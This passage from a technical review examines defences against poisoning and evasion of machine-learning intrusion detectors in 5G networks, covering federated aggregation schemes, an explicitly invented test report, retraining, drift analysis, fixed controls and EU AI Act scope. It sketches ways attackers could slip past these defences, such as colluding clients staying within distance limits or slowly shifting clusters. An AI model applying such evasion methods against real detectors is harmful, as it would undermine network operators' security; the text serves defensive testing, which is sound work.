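HRA worked surprisingly well given that seven of the ten clients were malicious. If all seven had sent the same false model, the geometric median would have been exactly that model, because more than half of the points would lie there. The server would have trusted the attackers and might have penalised the three honest clients. The paper calls the attacks coordinated, but the malicious updates were probably scattered, with some clients adding noise and others reversing their updates. Bulyan's high score also suggests this, because Bulyan too relies on agreement between clients. The experiment therefore shows that HRA can cope with a majority of attackers when their updates differ from one another.

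HRA's accuracy depends on two distance limits that Sheikhi and colleagues chose in preliminary experiments, although they say the method needs no knowledge of the attack and no tuning for each scenario. Raising the upper limit from 7.0 to 20.0 cut accuracy from 98.66 to 72.60 per cent, and raising the lower limit to 10.0 as well cut it to 55.35 per cent. They attribute the drop to excessive strictness towards honest clients, but higher limits accept more updates, so the more likely cause is that malicious ones got through. An operator who deploys HRA against an unknown attack would have to set these limits without first seeing how they affect accuracy under that attack.

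Several details weaken the results further. The paper says in one place that the data were unevenly divided among the clients and in another that each client received a representative share. It gives three different sizes for the 5G dataset: more than 3 million records, about 1.95 million, and, in a table of attack types, about 121,000. It also claims that HRA's lead over every other rule is statistically significant, but six of the nine published *p*-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

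None of the attackers adapted to HRA. The team acknowledges that a client could behave well until the server trusts it and then attack selectively, but did not test this. A harder test would have several malicious clients agree on one harmful direction and each stay just within 3.0 of the expected median, where every update gets a full score and improves the sender's reputation.

### Testing each model before averaging it

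A server can also use its own data to test each client's model. In *WeiDetect*, the server calculates each model's F1 score on a private validation set and fits a Weibull distribution to the scores. It uses this distribution to convert each score into a cumulative probability, keeps a set number of models with the highest probabilities, and averages them.

In the published algorithm, the Weibull step seems to add nothing to this selection. A cumulative probability always rises with the score, so a server could choose the same models by ranking their F1 scores directly.

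The test on validation data did help. Sameera K. M. and colleagues used 20 clients, three of them malicious, and split the data unevenly. The malicious clients either altered samples of a chosen class, using random noise or the gradient methods explained earlier (FGSM or PGD), or flipped the labels. The table shows recall for the attacked class.

| Attack | Plain averaging or rival defences | WeiDetect |
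|---|---|---|
| FGSM on 10% of samples, CIC-Darknet2020 | 3.6% with plain averaging | 74.6% |
| FGSM on 50% of samples, CIC-Darknet2020 | 0% with Krum | 67.6% |
| 50% of labels flipped, CIC-Darknet2020 | 0% with every rival defence | 73.0% |
| 50% of labels flipped, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | about 14% with Krum | over 91% |

Krum did badly here with only 15 per cent of the clients malicious, a much fairer test than the 70 per cent in the HRA study. The researchers suggest that when data is divided unevenly among the clients, honest updates also lie far apart, so a distance-based rule discards some of them.

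However, neither dataset tests whether poisoning can make a model classify an attack as benign, the error that matters most to an operator. CIC-Darknet2020 sorts traffic by whether it uses Tor or a virtual private network, and contains no attacks as such. The team used eight kinds of attack from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and lists no benign class. The experiments therefore show that poisoning can make a model confuse one kind of traffic with another, but they do not show how many false alarms the defended model would raise.

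The validation set is also a problem, because the team built it from samples that a model had already classified correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence. A client whose model is good at detecting a new or difficult attack scores no higher on such a set, and the server may drop it if the model does slightly worse on the easy samples. The server is also designed to discard honest clients with poor data, but in a mobile network these might be the small sites that most need help from the others.

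The attackers adapted in a limited way, by keeping only altered samples that the current shared model misclassified. They did not try to pass the server's test, and under the threat model they have no access to how the server combines the models. An attacker who guessed what the validation set contained could do well on common traffic and hide a backdoor in traffic that the set lacks.

### When the server can't read the updates

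Every defence discussed so far requires access to individual updates or models, which can reveal private data. Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, consider a server that follows the rules but tries to reconstruct a client's traffic from its updates. One remedy is additive homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

In the example with ten edge sites, such a server could recover only the sum of the updates, 9 × 1.0 − 10 = −1.0. It could divide by ten to get the average, −0.1, but hiding the individual updates for privacy also prevents it from taking the median, running Krum or detecting that one site sent −10.

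A compromise is to add the updates in small groups. If the ten sites form two groups of five, the server receives sums of 5.0 and −6.0, which show that the second group contains something odd. Dropping that group also discards four honest updates, and smaller groups reveal more about each member. Changing the groups every round would help identify the bad site but gradually reveal more about the others.

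SecureDyn-FL instead gives the inspection to a separate, trusted auditor, which passes on only the updates that it accepts. The auditor does three things:

1. It groups the updates with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as several overlapping clusters, and adjusts the clusters a little each round.
2. It measures how far each update lies from its cluster, allowing for how widely that cluster normally spreads, and how much this distance has changed since the previous round.
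3. It compares these two figures and the size of the update with limits that it keeps adjusting. It then accepts the update, reduces its weight or rejects it.

Whether this preserves privacy depends on who holds the keys. The paper describes an auditor that receives encrypted updates but also generates every client's key pair, which would let it decrypt those updates. In the paper's security proof, however, no single party has all the key information. If the auditor can read the updates, clients must trust it instead of the server. That may still be worthwhile when rival operators train together, because a neutral body could act as the auditor while one of the operators runs the server.

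Soomro and colleagues simulated 20 clients, up to half of them malicious, and divided data from networks of connected devices among them both evenly and unevenly. They report a peak accuracy of 99.01 per cent, with an F1 score of 98.9 per cent. These peak results don't show how well the detector performs under the worst attack.

According to the abstract, the auditor detects "stealthy and adaptive" poisoning, but the threat model excludes adaptive attacks and assumes that malicious clients do not collude. These exclusions matter because the auditor is itself an anomaly detector that learns from what the clients send. If a client makes its updates slightly more harmful each round, the clusters shift with them. This is the slow poisoning described earlier for detectors of backbone traffic, applied here to the defence. A tester could run this attack with one client and then with several that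 coordinate their updates.

### How many participants would be malicious?

The studies assume very different numbers of attackers, and none of them tested one who set out to get past the defence.

| Study | Clients | Malicious | How the data were divided | Attackers aimed at the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowroozi and colleagues, journal version | 10 | 1 (10%) | Ten segments | No |
| Sameera K. M. and colleagues | 20 | 3 (15%) | Very unevenly | No |
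| Soomro and colleagues | 20 | Up to 10 (50%) | Evenly and unevenly | Excluded from the threat model |
| Sheikhi and colleagues | 10 | 7 (70%) | Unevenly, though one passage says evenly | No |

One can object that the higher shares of malicious clients are implausible. If a million phones train a detector together, 15 per cent means 150,000 hijacked phones. An attacker with that many could launch a very large flood and might not care whether anyone detected it. The server may also choose only some of the phones for each round. On this view, a defence that survives 50 or 70 per cent protects against an unrealistic attack, and may reduce accuracy or discard honest clients.

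The objection is weaker where joining is easy, since one attacker with a few computers could pose as thousands of devices (a Sybil attack). An operator can make this harder by requiring a valid subscription for each client and limiting how many clients one customer may enrol.

The objection does not hold for small groups. The federated scheme in the 3GPP standards links analytics functions in different areas, and there may be only a handful of them. One compromised member is 10 per cent of a group of ten edge sites, 25 per cent of a group of four operators and half of a group of two. In each case, the attacker needs only one successful break-in or one dishonest employee, not a large number of hijacked devices.

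Attackers could control even 70 per cent of a small group if most members run the same supplier's software, because a single flaw or tampered update could then compromise seven sites out of ten at once. But those seven would probably act together, and the HRA experiment largely did not test that case. *WeiDetect* limits its attackers to a third of the clients, on the grounds that federated averaging does not converge beyond that.

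Comparing updates is also a weaker defence in small groups. If two operators send opposite updates, it is impossible to tell from the updates alone which is wrong. With three operators, two honest ones can outvote a malicious one only if their traffic is similar enough for their updates to agree. Operators of a factory network, a rural network and a city-centre network might send very different updates even if none of them is malicious.

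A tester should therefore base the tests on the list of members rather than on a standard percentage of malicious ones. For a small group, the tester should first make one member malicious, trying each member in turn, because harmful updates are harder to spot when they come from a site with unusual traffic. The tester should then compromise every member that shares a supplier and have them all send the same harmful update. For a large group of devices, the tester can estimate how many an attacker has the resources to hijack or enrol. In both cases, one honest member should hold examples of an attack that no other member has seen, so that the test also measures whether the defence lets the others learn about it.

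## Approving, retraining and monitoring a detector in service

After the evasion and poisoning tests, the operator has to decide whether to put the detector into service. It should set the pass marks before seeing the results, because almost any result is easy to justify afterwards.

The pass marks depend on the operator's circumstances. If analysts can investigate 240 alerts a day, the detector can raise at most ten an hour on average. If a UPF can withstand a flood for 30 seconds, detection and response together must take less than that. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard for AI in general, contains no such figures, but it requires operators to run their own tests before deployment, so a supplier's results aren't enough. It also recommends independent testers.

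Each result also needs a threat model stated in consistent terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US standards institute, offers a common vocabulary. According to the OECD's catalogue entry of the same name (2026), the taxonomy classifies attacks by when they happen in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides, so testers can use its terms but must look elsewhere for pass marks.

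### A report on an invented detector

The detector and all the figures below are invented. The detector reads PFCP messages, and the operator is considering using it to alert analysts or to have the network automatically drop the messages it flags. The testers replayed 200 attacks of each kind, all recorded after the training data, and ran the detector on two weeks of benign traffic.

| Invented report: PFCP detector, version 7 | Result | Pass mark | Met? |
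|---|---|---|---|
| Floods caught | 198 of 200 | 190 | Yes |
| False rule changes caught | 186 of 200 | 160 | Yes |
| False session deletions caught | 171 of 200 | 160 | Yes |
| False alerts an hour, average | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| False alerts in the worst hour | 31 | 40 | Yes |
| Evasion by floods, up to 100 queries each | 22 of 198 (11%) | 20% | Yes |
| Evasion by deletions, one blind change | 14 of 171 (8%) | 20% | Yes |
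| Evasion by deletions, up to 100 queries each | 77 of 171 (45%) | 20% | **No** |
| Backdoors planted in test copies and found | 9 of 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Backdoor search on version 7 | No trigger found | None found | Yes |
| Slowest 1% of decisions at peak load | 40 ms or more | 100 ms | Yes |
| **Decision** | **Accept for alerts; refuse for automatic dropping** | | |

The evasion rates count only attacks that the detector caught before the testers altered them. After each query, the attacker could see whether the detector raised an alert, but not the score.

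The decision was split because automatic dropping, like automatic disconnection, would show an intruder those answers. An intruder who kept changing the message would get 106 of 200 deletions through, including the 29 that the detector missed anyway. If the detector only alerts analysts, the intruder learns much less, and the 8 per cent figure is more relevant.

Automatically dropping flagged messages also makes the six false alerts an hour more serious. Analysts can dismiss 144 false alerts a day, but dropping those messages would disrupt real sessions.

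An operator with no other way to notice false deletions would be wrong to reject the detector outright. The report should therefore compare the detector with whatever it would replace, even if that is only a fixed limit.

Some of the passes are less certain than they look. The detector caught 85.5 per cent of deletions, but with 200 samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent. The backdoor search depends on how well the testers can find triggers, so the report includes the exercise with planted ones.

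A complete report would also identify the exact model file, the feature-extraction software, the threshold and the dates of the test data. If any of these changes, the results may no longer apply.

### A retraining cycle and how it can fail

Retraining produces a new detector, even if the supplier calls it an update. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests on it. An operator that retrains every month can't repeat every manual test, but it can automate most of them and run the rest only for larger changes.

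The cycle starts with the operator recording each sample's origin, as described earlier, and holding the sample for some weeks before training on it. If staff discover an intrusion during that time, they can remove the affected samples. The recorded origin is wrong if an attacker forged the sender's address, and the delay doesn't help if nobody discovers the intrusion.

The detector can also corrupt its own training data without any attacker. If the operator trains only on traffic that raised no alert, the current model determines which data the next one is trained on. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later receives. One remedy is for analysts to label a random sample of traffic, including traffic that raised no alert.

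The next step is to compare the old and new models on a trusted test set that the training software can't read or change. The set should contain benign traffic, replayed attacks and altered attacks. The comparison has to include the model that first passed the full tests, as well as last month's. Suppose each new model may have recall up to two percentage points lower than the one before. If recall falls by 1.5 points a month, every model passes, but after ten months recall has dropped from 99 to 84 per cent.

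The trusted set can go out of date. If a software update makes every SMF send heartbeat messages twice as often, a model trained on the new traffic may flag the old recordings as anomalous. The old model would classify those recordings correctly but raise false alerts on the live network, so the test would reject the new model even though it is the better one.

Adding recent traffic keeps the test set current but gives an attacker a way to poison it. The operator can generate some of the new traffic with its own phones and an emulated core, though a few test phones won't behave like a million subscribers. It is safer to keep the old and new traffic separate and report results for each. If a model does worse only on the old traffic, the operator should find out why before releasing it. Repeatedly choosing the best of many candidates on the same test set also makes the scores too optimistic,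 so the operator should reserve some test data for the final check.

A model that passes can first run in "shadow" mode, where it scores live traffic but nobody acts on its output. Shadow mode is good for measuring false alerts and delay. It measures recall poorly, because a week may pass without a real attack, so testers should replay known attacks during the trial. It also won't reveal a backdoor unless someone sends the trigger. The operator can then use the model at one site, and later at the others. The first site may be unrepresentative, since a detector that works in a quiet rural area could fail at a stadium.

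Finally, the operator keeps the old model ready in case the new one fails. ETSI recommends being able to restore a "known good state" and requires recovery plans that cover attacks on AI systems.

Restoring last month's model may not be enough to undo slow poisoning. In the earlier example, going back one month would lower the alert limit only from 105 requests a second to 84, so the operator needs to keep the original model as well. Each stored model also needs its own feature software, scaling values and threshold, because an old model given new features may produce meaningless scores. The operator can find such mismatches before an emergency by practising a restoration.

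### Telling drift from an attack

Traffic changes even when nobody is attacking the detector. ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, and lists data drift and data poisoning as possible causes.

A common way to measure drift is the population stability index, which compares how often a feature falls into each of several ranges. If *pᵢ* is the share of the reference data in range *i* and *qᵢ* is the share of the new data, the index is

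Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The population stability index is zero if the distribution of traffic has not changed. Suppose a link normally carries up to 20 session requests a second for 50 per cent of the time, 21 to 30 for 48 per cent, and 31 to 40 for 2 per cent. If an attacker who wants to poison the next model sends bursts of 40 a second for a tenth of the time, the shares become 45, 43.2 and 11.8 per cent, and the index rises to about 0.18.

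A software update that made phones reconnect in similar bursts would also give an index of 0.18. The index can show that traffic has changed but not who changed it, so the operator needs other evidence to establish that.

The first check is whether the model file still matches the approved copy. If it does, newly poisoned data can't have affected the model yet, and any change in its alerts must come from the traffic, the feature software or the threshold. Replaying a fixed set of recorded attacks through the whole system narrows down the cause. If their scores have changed, the fault is probably in the software or its settings.

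The operator can then compare the change with its maintenance records. Drift caused by an update should begin when the update does and appear wherever the new version runs. If rolling back the update at one site also reverses the drift there, the operator can be fairly confident that the update caused it. A change that affects only one site or a few subscriptions, and matches no known event, is more suspicious.

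Measurements from another part of the network are harder to fake. When thousands of phones reconnect after a power cut, registrations at the AMF rise along with session requests on the link to the UPF. Forged session requests would appear on that link without the rise in registrations. An attacker with enough real phones could produce both, but would need more resources.

The most useful test for suspected poisoning is to train two models, one with the doubtful data and one without, and run the trusted attack samples through both. If the model trained with the doubtful data misses one type of attack much more often, the operator should leave those data out, whatever their origin. Ordinary drift can have the same effect, so the test identifies harmful data but doesn't prove that anyone poisoned them.

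Sometimes an operator can't distinguish data poisoning from a legitimate change in traffic. An attacker who controls many real phones could wait for a software update and copy the bursts it causes. Each phone would then behave as an honest one might, so the operator couldn't identify the attack from any statistic calculated from that traffic. The operator has to weigh the consequences of each response instead, and might, for example, keep the approved model, stop retraining and accept more false alerts for a while. An attacker could trigger that pause to keep an ageing detector in service, so the pause needs a time limit and a person responsible for ending it.

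### Why fixed controls should stand behind the detector

Defending against some attacks doesn't require judging what traffic is normal. A fixed control applies the same rule regardless of earlier traffic, so an attacker can't poison it through training data. Three kinds of fixed control would have stopped or limited most of the PFCP attacks described earlier.

Operators can run PFCP inside an authenticated tunnel such as IPsec, which lets the UPF reject messages from anyone who isn't a genuine SMF. This would stop the attacker who posed as twelve SMFs before any messages reached the detector. Authentication doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a real SMF, because that SMF's messages carry valid credentials.

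Limiting a UPF to 100 session requests a second prevents a flood of 400 from exhausting its capacity. But if 20 genuine requests arrive in the same second, a single limit shared by all SMFs would admit only about five of them. A separate limit for each SMF is better because an SMF that floods the UPF can't use up the others' share. This works only if the SMFs are authenticated, since otherwise an attacker can pose as additional SMFs.

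Protocol checks reject messages that make no sense in context. For example, a UPF can reject a request to delete a session if the request comes from an SMF that doesn't control that session. This catches forged deletions that look normal on their own, the kind that single-packet detectors missed in *SAGE-5GC*.

The learned detector then handles only the cases that the rules can't settle, such as a compromised SMF that slowly deletes its own subscribers' sessions. If the detector misses an attack, the damage is limited. Fixed controls still need testing, because an engineer can write a rule too broadly or leave out an unusual message format.

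### A fixed check for nested GTP

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy built and measured a fixed control of this kind in *Mitigating Nested GTP Attacks* (draft, November 2026). In a nested attack on GTP-U, the tunnelling protocol for subscriber traffic, a phone hides a forged GTP-U packet inside its own data. The base station wraps this data in a normal tunnel. The UPF removes the outer layer and, if it has no check, follows the forged inner one. The traffic then appears to come from another subscriber, who receives the replies and may have to pay for them.

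The defence has three parts:

1. A small program in the UPF machine's network driver looks inside each tunnelled packet. If it finds UDP traffic addressed to port 2152, which GTP-U uses, it drops the packet before the UPF software receives it.
2. A second program reports the attack to the core, at most once every ten seconds for each sender address.
3. A third finds the subscriber, tells the SMF to end the session and the AMF to deregister the phone, and deletes the subscriber's profile so that the phone can't return.

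None of these parts uses machine learning. The researchers tested them on an emulated 5G network with two slices by sending 10,000 nested packets a second from one slice to a subscriber in the other.

| Measurement | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's round-trip time during the flood | Over 100 ms, with peaks over 500 ms | Same as before the attack |
| Victim's throughput during the flood | Almost always zero | 25 to 40 Mbit/s |
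| Attack packets reaching the victim | 500 to 1,200 a second | None |
| Average round trip with no attack, eMBB slice | 16.8 ms | 18.3 ms |
| Average round trip with no attack, URLLC slice | 19.1 ms | 20.5 ms |

The program took 0.34 to 0.38 microseconds on average to identify an attack packet. At 10,000 packets a second, that is less than 4 milliseconds of processing each second. Reporting took 0.988 milliseconds, excluding the time to cross the virtual network, and cutting off the attacker took another 132.6 milliseconds. About 1,300 more attack packets would arrive during that last step, but the first program would already be dropping them. The main advantage of the design is that the victim's protection doesn't depend on the slower response.

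AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy attribute the extra 1 to 2 milliseconds of round-trip time mostly to normal variation and to logging they added for the test. This is plausible because the check itself takes less than a thousandth of that time. However, the test network's normal delay was longer than the most demanding services allow, so the experiment can't show that the defence suits them. The researchers also say that machine-learning detectors respond too slowly to stop such a flood, but they didn't test one.

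The study tested one attacker replaying one crafted packet and didn't measure false alarms on varied benign traffic. An ordinary application using port 2152 would trigger the rule. The researchers suggest also checking whether the inner packet is addressed to the operator's own core. The program doesn't yet handle IPv6 or fragmented packets, and it can't read tunnels that are still encrypted when they reach it.

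The third part is riskier than the first. It identifies the attacker by the sender address inside the tunnel, and the researchers assume that the base station or another component has already verified this address. Without that check, an attacker could use another subscriber's address and get that subscriber's profile deleted. The researchers propose using the outer tunnel's identifier instead, which the phone can't forge, but they haven't implemented this. An operator could therefore approve the packet check but refuse the automatic deletion, just as it could accept the invented detector only for alerts.

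### What the standards add

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, a distinction that matters to an operator that wants to claim compliance. Developers must keep an audit trail for models and data, document where public training data came from, and publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. Developers and operators must design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, and repeat their checks on data when continuous learning produces a revised model. Operators must also keep logs. ETSI only recommends analysing those logs for drift or poisoning and monitoring performance over time, but a detector that retrains every month clearly needs both.

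ETSI's standard isn't specific to mobile networks, so an operator also has to consider 3GPP's study TR 33.738 and the O-RAN Alliance's rules on xApp access. The operator should test whether its own product enforces those access rules.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Article 15 of the AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements only for systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must maintain an appropriate level of all three throughout the system's life and declare its accuracy in the instructions. Paragraph 4, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives backup plans as one way to achieve robustness and requires developers to reduce harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Paragraph 5, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures against data poisoning "where appropriate".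 These duties match much of the testing described here, but Article 15 sets no minimum scores for it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028.

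A tool used only for cybersecurity is probably outside the first group. Recital 55 (in the text published by ai-act-law.eu) states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples place a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions outside the high-risk class, but they include no intrusion detector for a telecoms network.

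The system in the grid example also alerts security staff and works independently of the equipment controlling the grid. A 5G detector that automatically disconnects phones does more than alert staff. The 2026 regulation's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and its list of exclusions doesn't mention cybersecurity. If a false alarm could cut off a remote operation or an emergency call, an operator shouldn't rely on the recital alone, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

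The European Commission's guidance can't settle the question either. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which were out for consultation until 23 July 2026, state that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Suppliers that build detectors into phones or other radio equipment also need to check whether the detectors are high-risk under Annex I. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document, seen by the news outlet Euractiv, that would class AI cybersecurity components in connected devices as high-risk. The 2026 regulation narrows the Annex I category by excluding products that need outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. If a detector is high-risk, meeting the relevant conditions of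 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15.
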